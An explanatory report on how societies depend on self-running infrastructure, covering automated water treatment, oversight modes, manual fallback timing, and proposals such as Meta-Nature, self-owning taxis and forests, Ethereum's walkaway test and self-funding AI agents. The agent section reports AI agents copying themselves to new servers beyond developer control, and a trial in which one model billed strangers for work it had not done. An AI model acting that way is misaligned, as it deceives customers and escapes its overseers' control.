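# Societal dependence on self-running infrastructure and the resilience risks it creates

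## What self-running infrastructure is and what it means to depend on it

Self-running infrastructure is a system that supplies a service many people need and that normally operates, repairs or adjusts itself without continuous human control. Automatic power grids, blockchains, driverless taxi fleets and AI services already fit this definition at least partly. Proposals such as Meta-Nature and Nature 2.0 would go further and supply goods as an ecosystem does, with nobody continuously in charge. Automation can make a service fail less often, but it can also leave people less able to cope when the service does fail, because staff no longer have the skills or tools to do the work by hand, or there are no longer enough of them. The same system can have both effects, and evidence is needed to tell which is larger.

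### How control of a water plant passes to software

Cities draw water from lakes, reservoirs, rivers or aquifers and pump it to a plant that filters and disinfects it (Fortune, 2026). In a manually run plant, operators open the valves, start the pumps and read the gauges. Many plants now use programmable logic controllers for the routine work. These small industrial computers start a pump when a tank runs low and stop it when the tank is full. Operators monitor and command the equipment from a distance through the screens and communication links of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The controllers follow fixed rules to meet targets that people still choose.

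K-water, South Korea's public water company, has also handed some decisions to software. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, compares the old and new ways of dosing raw water with chemicals such as coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Under the old method, an operator tests the water in the plant's laboratory, compares the result with a reference table, sets the dose by hand, then checks the water and corrects the dose. Responding to a sudden change takes more than 30 minutes. Under the new method, sensors measure temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity in real time. Software assigns the water to one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae, and statistical models built from one to three years of data predict the dose. The plant then applies that dose and adjusts it based on the measured results. The software repeats its analysis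 every one to five minutes and controls all eight treatment processes. Shin puts the savings at about $6.8 million a year and lists 43 plants.

Staff still work at Hwaseong, where K-water piloted the system, but they exercise judgement about the chemical dose less often. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded 25 employees working there in four-person teams, with minimal human involvement in dosing. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a profile by the Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure certification scheme, lists as a benefit that the plant no longer relies on manual intervention when heavy rain clouds the water. That is a real gain, since half an hour is a long time to dose water wrongly. But bad weather also gave operators practice at the hardest part of the job. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity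 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, calls this hazard "AI Dependency". It warns that operators may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. It does not estimate how fast they lose those skills.

### The terms

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union law in defining *infrastructure* as the physical or virtual assets and systems essential to vital functions of society. Water mains and payment networks both qualify.

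A series of attacks in the United States illustrates most of the other terms. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers broke into the control technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. For a time the city could supply only what was in its water tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

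*Dependence* is reliance on a system whose loss would do serious harm before a substitute could take over. Braham depended on its plant because it had no other supply ready once the tower was empty. A household that waters its lawn with a timer uses automation but doesn't depend on it, because it can pick up a hose. Peterson (2024), a specialist in industrial control systems, says almost all small American water utilities also use automation without depending on it, since they automate for efficiency and can run by hand if they must. He advises them to refuse any upgrade that would make them dependent, because they could not afford the security work they would then need.

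*Resilience* is the ability to absorb a failure, keep essential services going and recover. Plymouth, a Minnesota city of about 80,000, lost its water system's communications in the same attacks, but its crews kept the system running with no effect on water levels or quality. *Manual fallback* is the staff, skills, tools and procedures that let people provide the service when the automatic system is off. In Minot, North Dakota, operators read gauges themselves and followed manual procedures for about 16 hours after a ransomware attack in March 2026, StateScoop reported. *Skill loss* is the decline of an ability people no longer practise because a machine does the task, as when an operator who has only ever used SCADA cannot run the pumps without it.

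An *override* is the power of a person or body to stop, correct or take over an automatic system, such as a switch that lets an operator run a pump regardless of the controller's commands. A *common-cause failure* occurs when many units fail at once because they share a component, supplier, model or rule. The July attacks came close to one. At least seven states reported interruptions to water or wastewater operations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a federal warning that attackers were tampering with internet-connected logic controllers, causing flooding and loss of pressure. But the damage was uneven, and Minnesota's IT agency stressed that a system on its list had not necessarily lost service. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it, as when a blackout stops the pumps at a waterworks.

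### Unattended, unstoppable, ownerless

People use "autonomous" to describe a system that needs no routine attention, one that nobody can stop, or one that nobody owns. These properties need not occur together.

A water plant can run unattended and still have an owner and someone who can always stop it. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* rule allows remote operation, but plants that treat for acute contaminants must have battery backup for the controls, standby operators, a daily in-person visit, a manual override for every function, and alarms for faults including pump failure, flooding and intrusion. Plants that draw on surface water must also demonstrate six months of operation under SCADA before the state approves them.

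A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The program carries out transactions automatically when its conditions are met. If the programmers included no function for halting or amending it, nobody, including them, can do so later without changing the blockchain. Speed can also prevent people from intervening, as with some grid controls that act within milliseconds, before an operator can press a stop button.

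A *DAO*, or decentralized autonomous organization, keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts instead of having managers run them. It is the usual candidate for an ownerless system, but members who can vote to change its rules can also stop it, though slowly, and it may take up much of their attention.

Systems that are unattended, have no override, or have no owner need different remedies. Drills help the staff of an unattended plant, but they don't help when a system has no override, however skilled the people on site are. Where nobody owns the system, it may be unclear who has the duty to pay for standby staff.

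### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen, who work on automation and on safety at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, sort the possible relations between people and AI systems into four modes and assign infrastructure tasks to each.

| Mode | What people do | Infrastructure task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (human-out-of-the-loop) | Nothing in routine operation; the system works within preset safety limits and fallbacks | Balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds; preventing cascading electrical failures |
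| Human-on-the-loop | Supervise, with the power to interrupt, override or reclaim control | Predictive maintenance (finding faults before equipment breaks) and steady-state operation |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each high-impact action before the system carries it out | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network after a failure |
| Human-in-command | Set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crisis management and disaster recovery, including large-scale failures and cyberwarfare |

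A key distinction is between a human on the loop, who supervises the system and may step in, and a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens. The same infrastructure may use several modes at once or switch between them. For example, a power grid can balance itself automatically while its operators approve each step of a restart. K-water's dosing appears to be human-on-the-loop, with software acting and staff watching.

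They argue that people should stay involved because AI systems learn from past data and can handle ordinary variation, whereas crises and cascading failures tend to be unlike anything in that data. They concede that people also do badly in crises, since stress and overload narrow their attention, and they want heavy investment in simulation and exercises. The argument is conceptual, drawing on the EU's AI Act, technical standards and crisis research, and they did not test how well people perform in each role.

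Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in a "timely" way, but they set no time limit. A supervisor may have full authority to take over a plant and still need two days to get it running.

### Time to manual control and time to harm

*Time to manual control* is how long people need, after the automatic system fails, to run the service safely themselves. Call it T_m, and call the time before serious harm begins T_h. Dependence is dangerous when

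T_m > T_h.

T_m runs from the fault until people are operating the system safely, and includes the time they need to notice the problem, decide to take over, reach the equipment and bring it under control. In Braham, T_h was the time the tower would last, and the city extended it by asking residents to use less water for a few hours. Wisconsin law makes a similar comparison, allowing a plant to run remotely only if the distribution system stores enough water "to allow response and resolution to problems". What counts as serious harm is a matter of judgement. Most people would not count a brief notice to boil water, such as the one that NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported from Clayton County, near Atlanta.

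Suppose a hospital has 24 hours of generator fuel when the automatic control of the regional grid fails. The generator has to start within 10 seconds, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Backup Power Keeps Hospitals Operating in Times of Crisis*. If it does, T_h is 24 hours. If grid crews can restore the supply by hand in 10 hours, the hospital has 14 hours to spare. If they need 36 hours, it runs out of fuel 12 hours too soon. A delivery of another 24 hours' fuel would raise T_h to 48 hours, enough to cover the 36-hour repair, provided that the truck arrives before the first tank is empty. The hospital could instead evacuate, but if moving the patients takes eight hours, managers must decide by hour 16, based on a forecast of when the power will return.

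American rules permit a hospital like this one. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires a plan for up to 96 hours but does not require 96 hours of fuel on site. According to Health Facilities Management, the safety code NFPA 99 likewise asks hospitals to assess shortfalls, not to stockpile, and leaves evacuation as an option. A federal rule quoted in SSR's *CMS Emergency Preparedness Final Rule (EPFR) Impacts Generator Loading and Operation* requires hospitals with fuel on site to plan how they will keep emergency power running. The plan may therefore depend on a refuelling contract, which is its weakest point. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns infrastructure operators that in a crisis they will compete with one another for fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders. A supplier who can easily refill one hospital may not be able to refill every hospital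 in the region on the same night.

Neither time is a fixed number. If crews usually restore power in 10 hours but need more than 24 in one outage out of ten, the hospital faces a one-in-ten chance of running dry each time, before any refuelling. And the inequality covers only what happens once a failure has occurred. The yearly risk also depends on how often failures come:

harmful failures per year = failures per year × probability that T_m > T_h.

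Suppose automation cuts a service's failures from ten a year to one, but the chance of missing the deadline rises from 1% to 20% because the staff are out of practice. Harmful failures then double, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. If the chance rises only to 5%, they halve to 0.05. An advocate of automation can therefore be right that failures become rarer, and a critic can be right that staff respond less reliably, yet either can be wrong about whether harmful failures increase.

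### People, institutions and markets

For individuals, dependence is a matter of whether they have the skills to work without automation. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), advice for water utilities in Florida, warns that operators with long experience of SCADA may "simply do not know what manual operation truly is". It suggests starting with table-top exercises rather than a full shutdown, and having veterans teach newer staff. The best evidence on this point comes from experiments that give people automatic help and then withdraw it, because they can separate the effect of the help from differences between the people. However, these experiments tend to test narrow tasks over short periods.

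An institution can have skilled staff but too few of them. Braham's public works department has two people. Since the attack, the city has kept the plant off the internet, so staff must be inside the building to change the treatment, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor said that hiring another person would strain the budget. Two people can cover an emergency, but it is much less clear that they could follow CISA's advice to be ready to run in isolation for weeks or months, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Staff capacity may also shrink over time if AI displaces labour and leaves fewer opportunities for people to intervene, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect in *Load-Bearing* (2026).

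Surveys, audits and drills provide evidence about institutions, some of it stronger than the rest. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity* calls it encouraging that a high share of utilities reported being able to run fully by hand, but it also raises the question of how many enforce their written security policies. A survey answer records what a manager believes, while a timed drill measures T_m. Real failures also measure T_m, under harsher conditions, but they are few and were not selected to be representative.

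In markets, the problem comes from shared suppliers and shared signals. A firm may have a sound fallback, only for all its competitors to turn to the same substitute within the same hour. Traders who follow the same automatic forecast may all sell at once while it works, then all hesitate when it fails. Studying a single operator or plant would not reveal these effects, but outages of widely used AI services can, because they take the same tool away from many users at once. The remaining quantity, the number of failures per year, comes from long service records, and it is usually where the case for automation is strongest. A plant that has run for ten years without a stoppage has a very good record but no recent measurement of T_m, because nobody has had to take over in that time.

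## Proposals for infrastructure that provides goods as nature does

Nobody manages a wild forest, yet people can take timber, fruit and firewood from it. Several writers and engineers want machines to supply goods on similar terms. K-water's software sets the chemical dose at a treatment plant, but a public company still owns the plant and employs people there. These proposals would remove the owner or the manager as well. Their authors agree on little else: Kenji Saito wants to abolish money, for example, whereas Trent McConaghy wants machines to earn it and share it out. (The comparison with nature has other uses too: Rao, in *New Nature*, applies it to technologies with laws of their own that legislators cannot repeal.)

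### Meta-Nature

In *A Path to Meta-Nature*, Saito (2022), of Waseda University's business school, argues that earthquakes, floods and pandemics do so much damage because of the way societies organise production. Factories rely on specialised suppliers, often on other continents, so a closure in one place stops work in many others. His example is the semiconductor shortage of 2021, when disasters closed plants, firms laid off workers, and difficulty rehiring them then slowed the recovery. He proposes shortening supply chains until most goods come from nearby resources.

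Saito illustrates the problem with Leonard Read's essay "I, Pencil" (1958), in which a pencil describes its own manufacture and remarks that no single person on earth knows how to make it. Read meant this as praise for markets, in which strangers cooperate without anyone directing them. Saito likes the absence of a director but objects to the specialisation. People who make only one thing have to buy everything else, so they need money. The state issues the money and demands it back as tax, which obliges people to work. It also offers them security, which encourages them to give up providing for themselves. Saito cites the designer Buckminster Fuller, who called specialisation a fancy form of slavery.

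In Meta-Nature, pencils "grow on a tree". Saito explains in a footnote that this is a metaphor for an automated facility that gathers nearby materials and makes pencils or something equivalent, which robots may deliver to whoever needs them. People collect goods and services much as hunter-gatherers collect food. They also tend the system, adjusting it to produce what they want.

No such infrastructure exists, so Saito takes examples from science fiction. In James Hogan's novels about Saturn's moon Titan, a forest of factories turns out industrial products, and "taming the forest" means configuring the machines. In Yuba Isukari's *Yokohama Station SF*, a railway station that rebuilds itself has spread across 99% of Japan's main island, and people outside it live on what comes out of it. Saito cites the novel to illustrate that way of life, but the station spread because its automatic construction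 ran out of control, which is at least as relevant to the question of who could stop such a system.

The machines would need a way to share materials. A computer's operating system divides memory and processing time among programs, and Saito thinks finance does the same for civilisation, but gives more of the earth's resources to people with more money. In 2011 he proposed an "Earth-Scale OS" that would coordinate the use of resources directly and make finance obsolete. He regards Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, as an early prototype because people can program the rules of a business on it. Under Meta-Nature, this operating system would merge with the businesses that run on it. Someone who wanted a new product would adjust and connect existing machines instead of founding a company, much as "no-code" tools let people assemble software without programming. The 2022 paper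 does not explain how the system would allocate copper if two communities wanted the same supply.

Saito works backwards from the finished system to the present. He varies two things, the level of automation and the degree to which society runs without central administration, and he assumes that full automation will take longer. In chronological order, the stages are:

- **Version 0, the 2020s.** The component technologies are in early use, including blockchain applications and virtual worlds that might replace some long-distance trade and travel.
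- **Version 1, "mashup organizations".** A company or charity consists almost entirely of small outside services that somebody has combined, so that people can program it like an app. Many users get the services free. This stage already needs a working Earth-Scale OS.
- **Version 2, Meta-Nature with human agents.** A networked AI coordinates resources, but people still do some of the sensing and physical work. Saito compares this to Bruce Sterling's story "Maneki Neko", in which people do favours for strangers because their devices recommend it.
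- **Version 3, complete Meta-Nature.** Machines do the remaining work too.

Saito calls the communities of version 2 "true DAOs" because they run on gifts and have no administrators or votes. He dismisses token-voting DAOs as stock companies on a blockchain, dominated by whoever holds the most tokens.

By version 3, labour has disappeared or changed drastically. Saito argues that when nobody produces, it makes little sense to call anyone a consumer, and money declines. He expects this decline and thinks people ought to help bring it about. If they keep money while automation advances, he argues, either workers will compete with ever cheaper machines for ever lower wages while a few owners take the profits, or a central administration will pay everyone a basic income and they will become "de facto slaves" who can live only within its limits.

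He expects Meta-Nature in the second half of this century, though he calls this a rough estimate based on the progress of automation. He argues that machines could eventually do all the work because human bodies and minds obey the laws of physics, so machines should be able to match them. He grants that people can fairly question whether the resources to build it all can be properly allocated. In response to the fear that people would consume without limit if goods were free, he argues that what people want depends on the society they live in and would change with it.

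Saito concedes to Read that even in Meta-Nature, nobody will be able to make a pencil by hand. This is a large concession for a scheme meant to protect people from disasters. Short local supply chains should limit how far a failure spreads, but Saito does not discuss what people with no manual fallback would do if the nearest facility stopped.

### Nature 2.0 and the taxi that owns itself

McConaghy founded Ocean Protocol, a network for trading data, and BigchainDB, a blockchain database. He published his essay on Nature 2.0 on 6 June 2018. According to a summary by the basic-income network BIEN, the essay starts from the DAO, which he defines as "autonomous code that can own stuff". With AI, the code can also make decisions. His first example is a program that generates a picture, sells it online for cryptocurrency, keeps the money and repeats the process. The program accumulates money without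 human control, and McConaghy thought it was feasible with 2018 technology.

A taxi could work the same way. The extracts in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0* give the main steps, and an older version of the idea gives more detail on hailing the ride. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, described self-owning taxis to the BBC in 2015, and *terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) quotes him at length. The description below combines the two accounts.

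1. A passenger posts a trip on an online market. The software of nearby taxis replies with prices, based on such things as how far away each car is and how much fuel it has. The passenger, or the passenger's phone, chooses by price, by the quality of the car and by its record of completing rides.
2. The car drives the passenger to the destination, and the fare goes into a digital wallet that the car's software controls.
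3. The software pays for fuel and maintenance. There is no driver to pay, and no shareholder.
4. The software sends the profit to a blockchain set up to pay a basic income. Hearn's taxi would first keep a modest reserve for bad times.
5. That blockchain divides the money equally among everyone who has supplied some proof of being human, even an imperfect one.

Suppose a taxi takes $6,000 a month in fares and spends $4,000, leaving $2,000 to give away. Fifty such taxis in a town of 10,000 people would pay each resident $10 a month. A living income would require far more than taxis, and McConaghy, who credits J.P. Doomernik with the idea, also mentions trucks, roads, wind farms and power grids, though more briefly. Presumably a road would charge tolls and pay for its own resurfacing, and a grid would sell electricity and pay for new cables.

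Extending self-ownership from taxis to infrastructure such as power grids increases how much people stand to lose. A passenger whose taxi fails to arrive can usually find another way home, but few towns have a second power grid. People would also rely on these machines for both service and income. If a self-owning grid failed for a month, its customers would lose their electricity and some of the money they might have spent on a substitute.

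McConaghy also starts from nature. Some countries have already given legal rights to rivers and other natural systems, and he suggests adding AI to make decisions and a blockchain wallet to make payments, so that a river would depend less on human stewards. *Web3 notes* (Fairhead, 2018) records a similar plan for a farm, from a session on Nature 2.0: raise money by selling tokens, buy the farm, install sensors, put it under a DAO, and let an AI model hire, fire, invest and buy supplies. Its open questions include "what happens when the roads want to eat the forests?" Two self-owning systems may need the same land, with no owner to negotiate for either.

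McConaghy himself has a broader worry about AI-run DAOs, which he calls a double-edged sword. Nature 2.0 is his positive framing of them. In the less positive framing, "we inadvertently give all our control to the bots". He asks readers to do their best to make sure the good version prevails.

His plans for his own network, Ocean, show more concretely how he would hand over control. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, he said that Ocean would eventually become a public utility that nobody owned, and that asking who governed it would be like asking who governs the air. At the time of the interview, any three of five keyholders could approve a change to most of the software, so that bugs in the young system could be fixed quickly. As the code stabilised, the team would give up its powers one by one and finally remove the keys.

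After that, the only way to change the system would be a *hard fork*, in which someone writes new software, copies the existing records into it and tries to persuade the people who run the network's computers to switch. If only half of them agree, the network splits in two. McConaghy considers such splits healthy, but he describes hard forks as painful to organise and thinks a network can manage one perhaps every three to six months. That might work as an override for a data market, but it would be far too slow for a power grid.

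### Forests that own themselves

The terra0 project began as a work of art at the Berlin University of the Arts, but the 2016 paper describing it is unusually specific about how the system would work. Seidler and colleagues wanted to create a forest that sells its own timber, pays off its purchase price and eventually owns itself.

First, the founders raise money and buy the land. They sign it over to a smart contract that represents the forest, and in return the contract issues tokens that work like bonds. At this stage the forest nominally owns itself but owes its whole value to the token holders.

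Every six months, a program on an ordinary server fetches satellite pictures of the land and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees. Blockchains cannot fetch data from the internet, so an *oracle*, a service that copies outside data onto a blockchain, passes the results to the contract. The contract then works out how many cubic metres of wood buyers can remove without shrinking the forest or slowing its growth below a set rate, and sells that amount as "Woodtokens". The buyers fell and remove the trees themselves, so the forest needs no employees.

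The contract uses the income to buy back the founders' tokens. Once it has them all, nobody outside has any claim on the forest, and it can save up to buy more land. The paper gives a simplified calculation. A medium-old spruce forest costs about €1 per square metre, or €10,000 per hectare. A hectare yields up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year, which sells at €30 per cubic metre. The time needed to pay off the debt is therefore

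€10,000 ÷ (10 × €30 per year) ≈ 33 years.

The paper points out that this estimate ignores the rising value of the trees as they age. The estimate also leaves out interest, taxes, storms and the cost of running the server, all of which would lengthen the wait.

This was the simplest of three versions. The contract follows fixed rules, and the founders have to adjust the program from outside for the forest to expand. In the middle version, the contract does all the calculations itself, sets prices using market databases, and favours the most profitable kinds of tree. In the most ambitious version, an AI runs the forest and sets up copies of itself on other land with different settings, so that the more competitive variants spread. Seidler and colleagues list seven criteria for an autonomous agent, including funding itself, adapting to its surroundings and replicating. By their count, the simplest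 version meets three. The more ambitious versions give more weight to profit, which could make the forest more fragile. If the contract kept only the most profitable species, a single pest could cause a common-cause failure by destroying most of the trees at once.

The group has since moved away from the idea of a forest that trades. Its later Autonomous Forest project explores taking a forest out of the market, according to Bankless. For an exhibition in Pittsburgh, the group also designed a tree that owns its land and issues yearly "certificates of care" to the museum that waters and prunes it, according to the Carnegie Museum of Art.

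The novelist Karl Schroeder has a related idea he calls *deodands*, which are AI systems that act for an ecosystem as though they were that ecosystem. The name comes from old English law, where a deodand was an object forfeited to the Crown because it had caused someone's death. Schroeder has explored the theme in fiction, including the novel *Stealing Worlds*, and in talks such as the one in OODA Loop's *Matt Devost and Karl Schroeder Discuss The Future of Exponential Innovation* (2023). Schroeder (2020) remarked in his introduction to *The Suicide of Our Troubles* that he had been writing about personhood for natural systems for twenty years.

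In a survey of blockchain projects in ecology, the Agosto Foundation says a deodand would sell limited rights to use its resources and spend the proceeds on its own upkeep. It would hire guards to keep out anyone who took too much, scientists to monitor the ecosystem, and programmers and engineers to improve its algorithms and sensors. Unlike Meta-Nature, which abolishes work, a deodand would create jobs for people. It also has different priorities from the other systems. A self-owning taxi exists to serve passengers, but a deodand for a watershed would put the watershed first, and might refuse water to a town in a drought because the fish needed it. The town would then face a shortage even though the system was working as designed.

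### Ethereum's walkaway test

Taxis and forests that own themselves are still mostly proposals, but Ethereum is already in use. It still relies on its developers, who upgrade the software that everyone on the network runs. Vitalik Buterin, its co-founder, wants it to be able to run without them. In a New Year's Day post in 2026, he applied what he calls the *walkaway test* to applications, which he said should keep running without interference from third parties (Fortune, 2026). On 12 January he applied the test to Ethereum itself.

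ForkLog (2026) summarises the second post. Buterin compares a good application to a hammer, which belongs to its buyer and goes on working whatever happens to the firm that made it. Applications cannot be like that if the blockchain under them needs constant attention. Ethereum should therefore reach a point where people could "ossify" it, or stop changing it, if they wanted to. Developers could still improve it, but its value should not depend on features that they have yet to build. He sets seven conditions:

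1. **Quantum resistance.** A future quantum computer must not be able to break the cryptography that protects people's funds. Buterin wants this done without delay.
2. **Room to grow.** The network must be able to handle far more traffic. One technique lets computers check a short mathematical proof that a batch of transactions is valid instead of rerunning them all, and another lets each computer check samples of the data instead of downloading everything.
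3. **Records that stay manageable.** The list of all balances and contracts must remain usable after decades at thousands of transactions per second, and computers must still be able to keep up with it.
4. **Flexible accounts.** Users should be able to set their own rules for who can authorise a payment. At present most accounts depend on one standard type of digital signature.
5. **Safe pricing.** Users pay a fee called gas for computation. The prices must not let an attacker clog the network cheaply.
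6. **Decentralised staking.** Validators, who confirm transactions, put down a deposit ("stake") that they can lose if they cheat. The economics of this must not push control into a few hands over time.
7. **Decentralised block building.** No small group should be able to decide which transactions go into each new batch, or block.

Buterin wants to meet at least one condition a year. Once all of them are met, most improvements would come from better versions of the software that runs the network. Validators would vote on changes to a few settings, as they already do for the limit on computation per block, and the network would no longer need regular hard forks.

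Developers have much to do before they can leave. In February, the Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that has guided the project since its early days, listed flexible accounts and the growth of the records among its priorities for the year. In July, Buterin published a revised long-term plan. According to Four Pillars (2026), the plan schedules quantum resistance earlier than February's version did. It also has six hard forks, the last by 2029, instead of seven stretching past 2030. Until the last fork, users will depend on the developers to make very large changes safely.

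The Ethereum Foundation (2026) adopted the walkaway test as its "ultimate goal" in a mandate dated 13 March 2026. Under the mandate, the protocol and its core applications should "continue to reliably function and evolve" without any help from the Foundation or the people who now develop the software. This goes further than Buterin's version in one respect, because a frozen system can run without developers, but one that continues to evolve needs new people to take over the work.

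The Foundation calls its method "subtraction". It limits itself to critical tasks that nobody else will reliably do, and hands each one over as soon as another group can manage it. Its remaining tasks include core upgrades, security work and crisis coordination. It admits that several earlier attempts to create other stewards for Ethereum died out. The mandate also requires staff to build without central intermediaries or kill switches, so that nobody can shut the system down or censor its users.

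This test is useful for any infrastructure. A water utility could ask whether its plant would keep running if the company that supplied its control software went bankrupt. But the test covers only dependence on the supplier. A system that passes might still do harm because of a flaw in its rules, and without a kill switch the users would have to agree on new software while the harm continued. The Foundation accepts this risk because it fears the people who might control the switch more than it fears the flaw. That choice is reasonable for a ledger meant to resist censorship, but it would be much harder to defend for a water utility's chlorine pump.

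### AI agents that pay their own way

The idea of software that pays its own running costs is nearly as old as Bitcoin. Seidler and colleagues quote a 2011 forum post that described a program with its own wallet, which would buy computing power and sell services to people or other programs. In the same discussion, the programmer Gregory Maxwell sketched a file-storage service called StorJ. Users would pay it to keep a file online, and it would delete the file if the money ran out. It could not find new servers by itself, so it would invite bids from people to write a script that moved it to one.

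Language models can now write such scripts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, describes an AI agent that earns money online, pays for its own computing, changes its strategy when it needs to and copies itself to new servers. Customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent controls. It can survive as long as

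expected revenue ≥ cost of AI models + tools + computing + storage + transaction fees,

with a reserve for bad months. In the paper's illustration, a job such as designing a poster brings in $5 and running costs take $0.75, leaving $4.25 for the reserve or for a copy. The authors argue that the necessary technology already exists.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three ways to allocate the earnings of an agent's copies. Each copy may keep everything it earns, which leaves the developer with no control or income. The copies may instead use a shared wallet, or each may have a private wallet for its own costs and a second one that it shares with the developer, as a kind of tax. A developer who earns nothing from the copies has little reason to repair them, so the choice also affects resilience.

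Some developers are already building such agents. The documentation for Conway Research's *automaton* defines it as an agent that runs continuously, improves and replicates itself, and needs no human operator, and says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Yet the same page has a note from the creator about buying more servers to house the agents, and an offer to fix whatever breaks. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* describes a hypothetical agent that writes a newsletter, collects subscriptions and pays for its own hosting. EigenCloud has built an agent that draws cartoons, and it expects such agents to become businesses that people can invest in.

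*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to proposing infrastructure. Xu wants AI agents to take part in the economy as the equals of humans, and argues that they need blockchains because they have no legal identity and cannot currently own assets. The proposed design has five layers. At the bottom, blockchain networks coordinate hardware and energy. The second layer gives agents digital identities and reputations, the third gives them tools to find information and act on it, and the fourth handles payments. In the top layer, agents govern themselves collectively through decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

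How much a wallet adds to an agent is open to doubt. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a wallet lets an agent trade without human approval but doesn't make it more intelligent, and that agents have also used ordinary financial systems. According to the survey, AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns, while blockchain developers mean that outsiders can't tamper with it or shut it down. An agent could therefore be autonomous in the blockchain sense and still do its job badly.

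For now, agents are poor at supporting themselves. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven leading models, each with $300 and a computer, ran businesses for 72 hours. They earned nothing, though one billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Even an agent that made money would need people for some things. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI runs a small online business, but a human had to open the accounts because an AI cannot legally do so.

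Self-funding also adds a way for a service to fail. When an ordinary water company goes bankrupt, an administrator can usually keep the pumps running while creditors' claims are settled. An agent built to shut down when it runs out of money would stop at once, even if its equipment still worked.

The table sets out how each system would work if its designers succeeded.

| Proposal | Who supplies | Who owns it | Who may stop it | What people must still do |
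|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Nature (version 3) | Local automated facilities and delivery robots | Nobody | Saito names nobody | Adjust the machines and collect the goods |
| Nature 2.0 taxi | A driverless car | The car's own software, as a DAO | Anyone who still holds control keys; after that, only users who switch to new software | Maintain the car; prove they are human to get the income |
| terra0 forest | A smart contract that sells felling rights | The contract, in debt to token holders until it buys them out | Nobody through the contract, though whoever runs the image server could cut off its data | Fell and remove the trees; run the server |
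| Deodand | An AI that sells limited use of an ecosystem | The ecosystem, as a legal person | Presumably the courts | Guard, study and maintain it for pay |
| Ethereum, once it passes the walkaway test | Validators' computers | Nobody | No single body; users and validators could jointly adopt new software | Run the computers, vote on settings, improve the programs |
| Self-funding AI agent | Software on rented servers | The agent or its developer, depending on the wallet | Any firm that can cut off its servers or AI model | Provide servers and models; open bank accounts |

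## Do the assumptions behind these proposals hold?

Few of these systems exist, so the case for or against them rests mainly on argument. Their designers assume, to varying degrees, that machines can do all the necessary work, that local production is safer than long supply chains, that machines without owners would give their profits to people, that systems modelled on ecosystems are robust, and that no one will dominate a system that no one rules. Their critics and most regulators make a sixth assumption, that a human override makes a system safer.

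### Complete automation

Saito's argument from physics makes complete automation possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could afford to build the machines or keep them working.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that physical output could double roughly every year if machines made everything, including more machines. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do any cognitive job at a competitive cost. Such an AI could also run machinery, because people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the 1940s. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Binder calculates the growth rate from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another.

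The six-week figure leaves out running costs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows $25,000 a year in running costs for a $100,000 robot, and still estimates that the robot could pay for a second one in six months. That implies earnings of about $225,000 a year, a ninth of which would go on running costs. On these numbers, owners could afford to maintain their robots, provided that spare parts are available to buy.

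Engineers who design self-copying factories worry more about whether a factory can make its own parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) uses the word *closure* for a factory's ability to supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needs. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on a lunar factory for the same project, cite estimates that space manufacturing could reach 90–96% closure. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. By their calculation, going from 90% to full closure could require processing 10 to 10,000 times as much raw material. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue that a factory need not start out closed. In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment is landed on the Moon, people operate it remotely at first, and it makes more of its own parts over about 20 years.

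Even where machines could do a job, it may not be worth having them do it. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can perform all work but computing power is limited at any moment, so using it for one task means giving up another. He separates *bottleneck* work, without which growth would stall, from *supplementary* work such as hospitality and crafts. People may keep some supplementary work for good because, as Fortune (2026) summarised the argument, it isn't important enough to bother replacing. But machines in the model eventually take over all bottleneck work, which includes energy production and infrastructure maintenance. This favours Saito on the jobs that matter most here, though the result describes a distant limit and gives no date.

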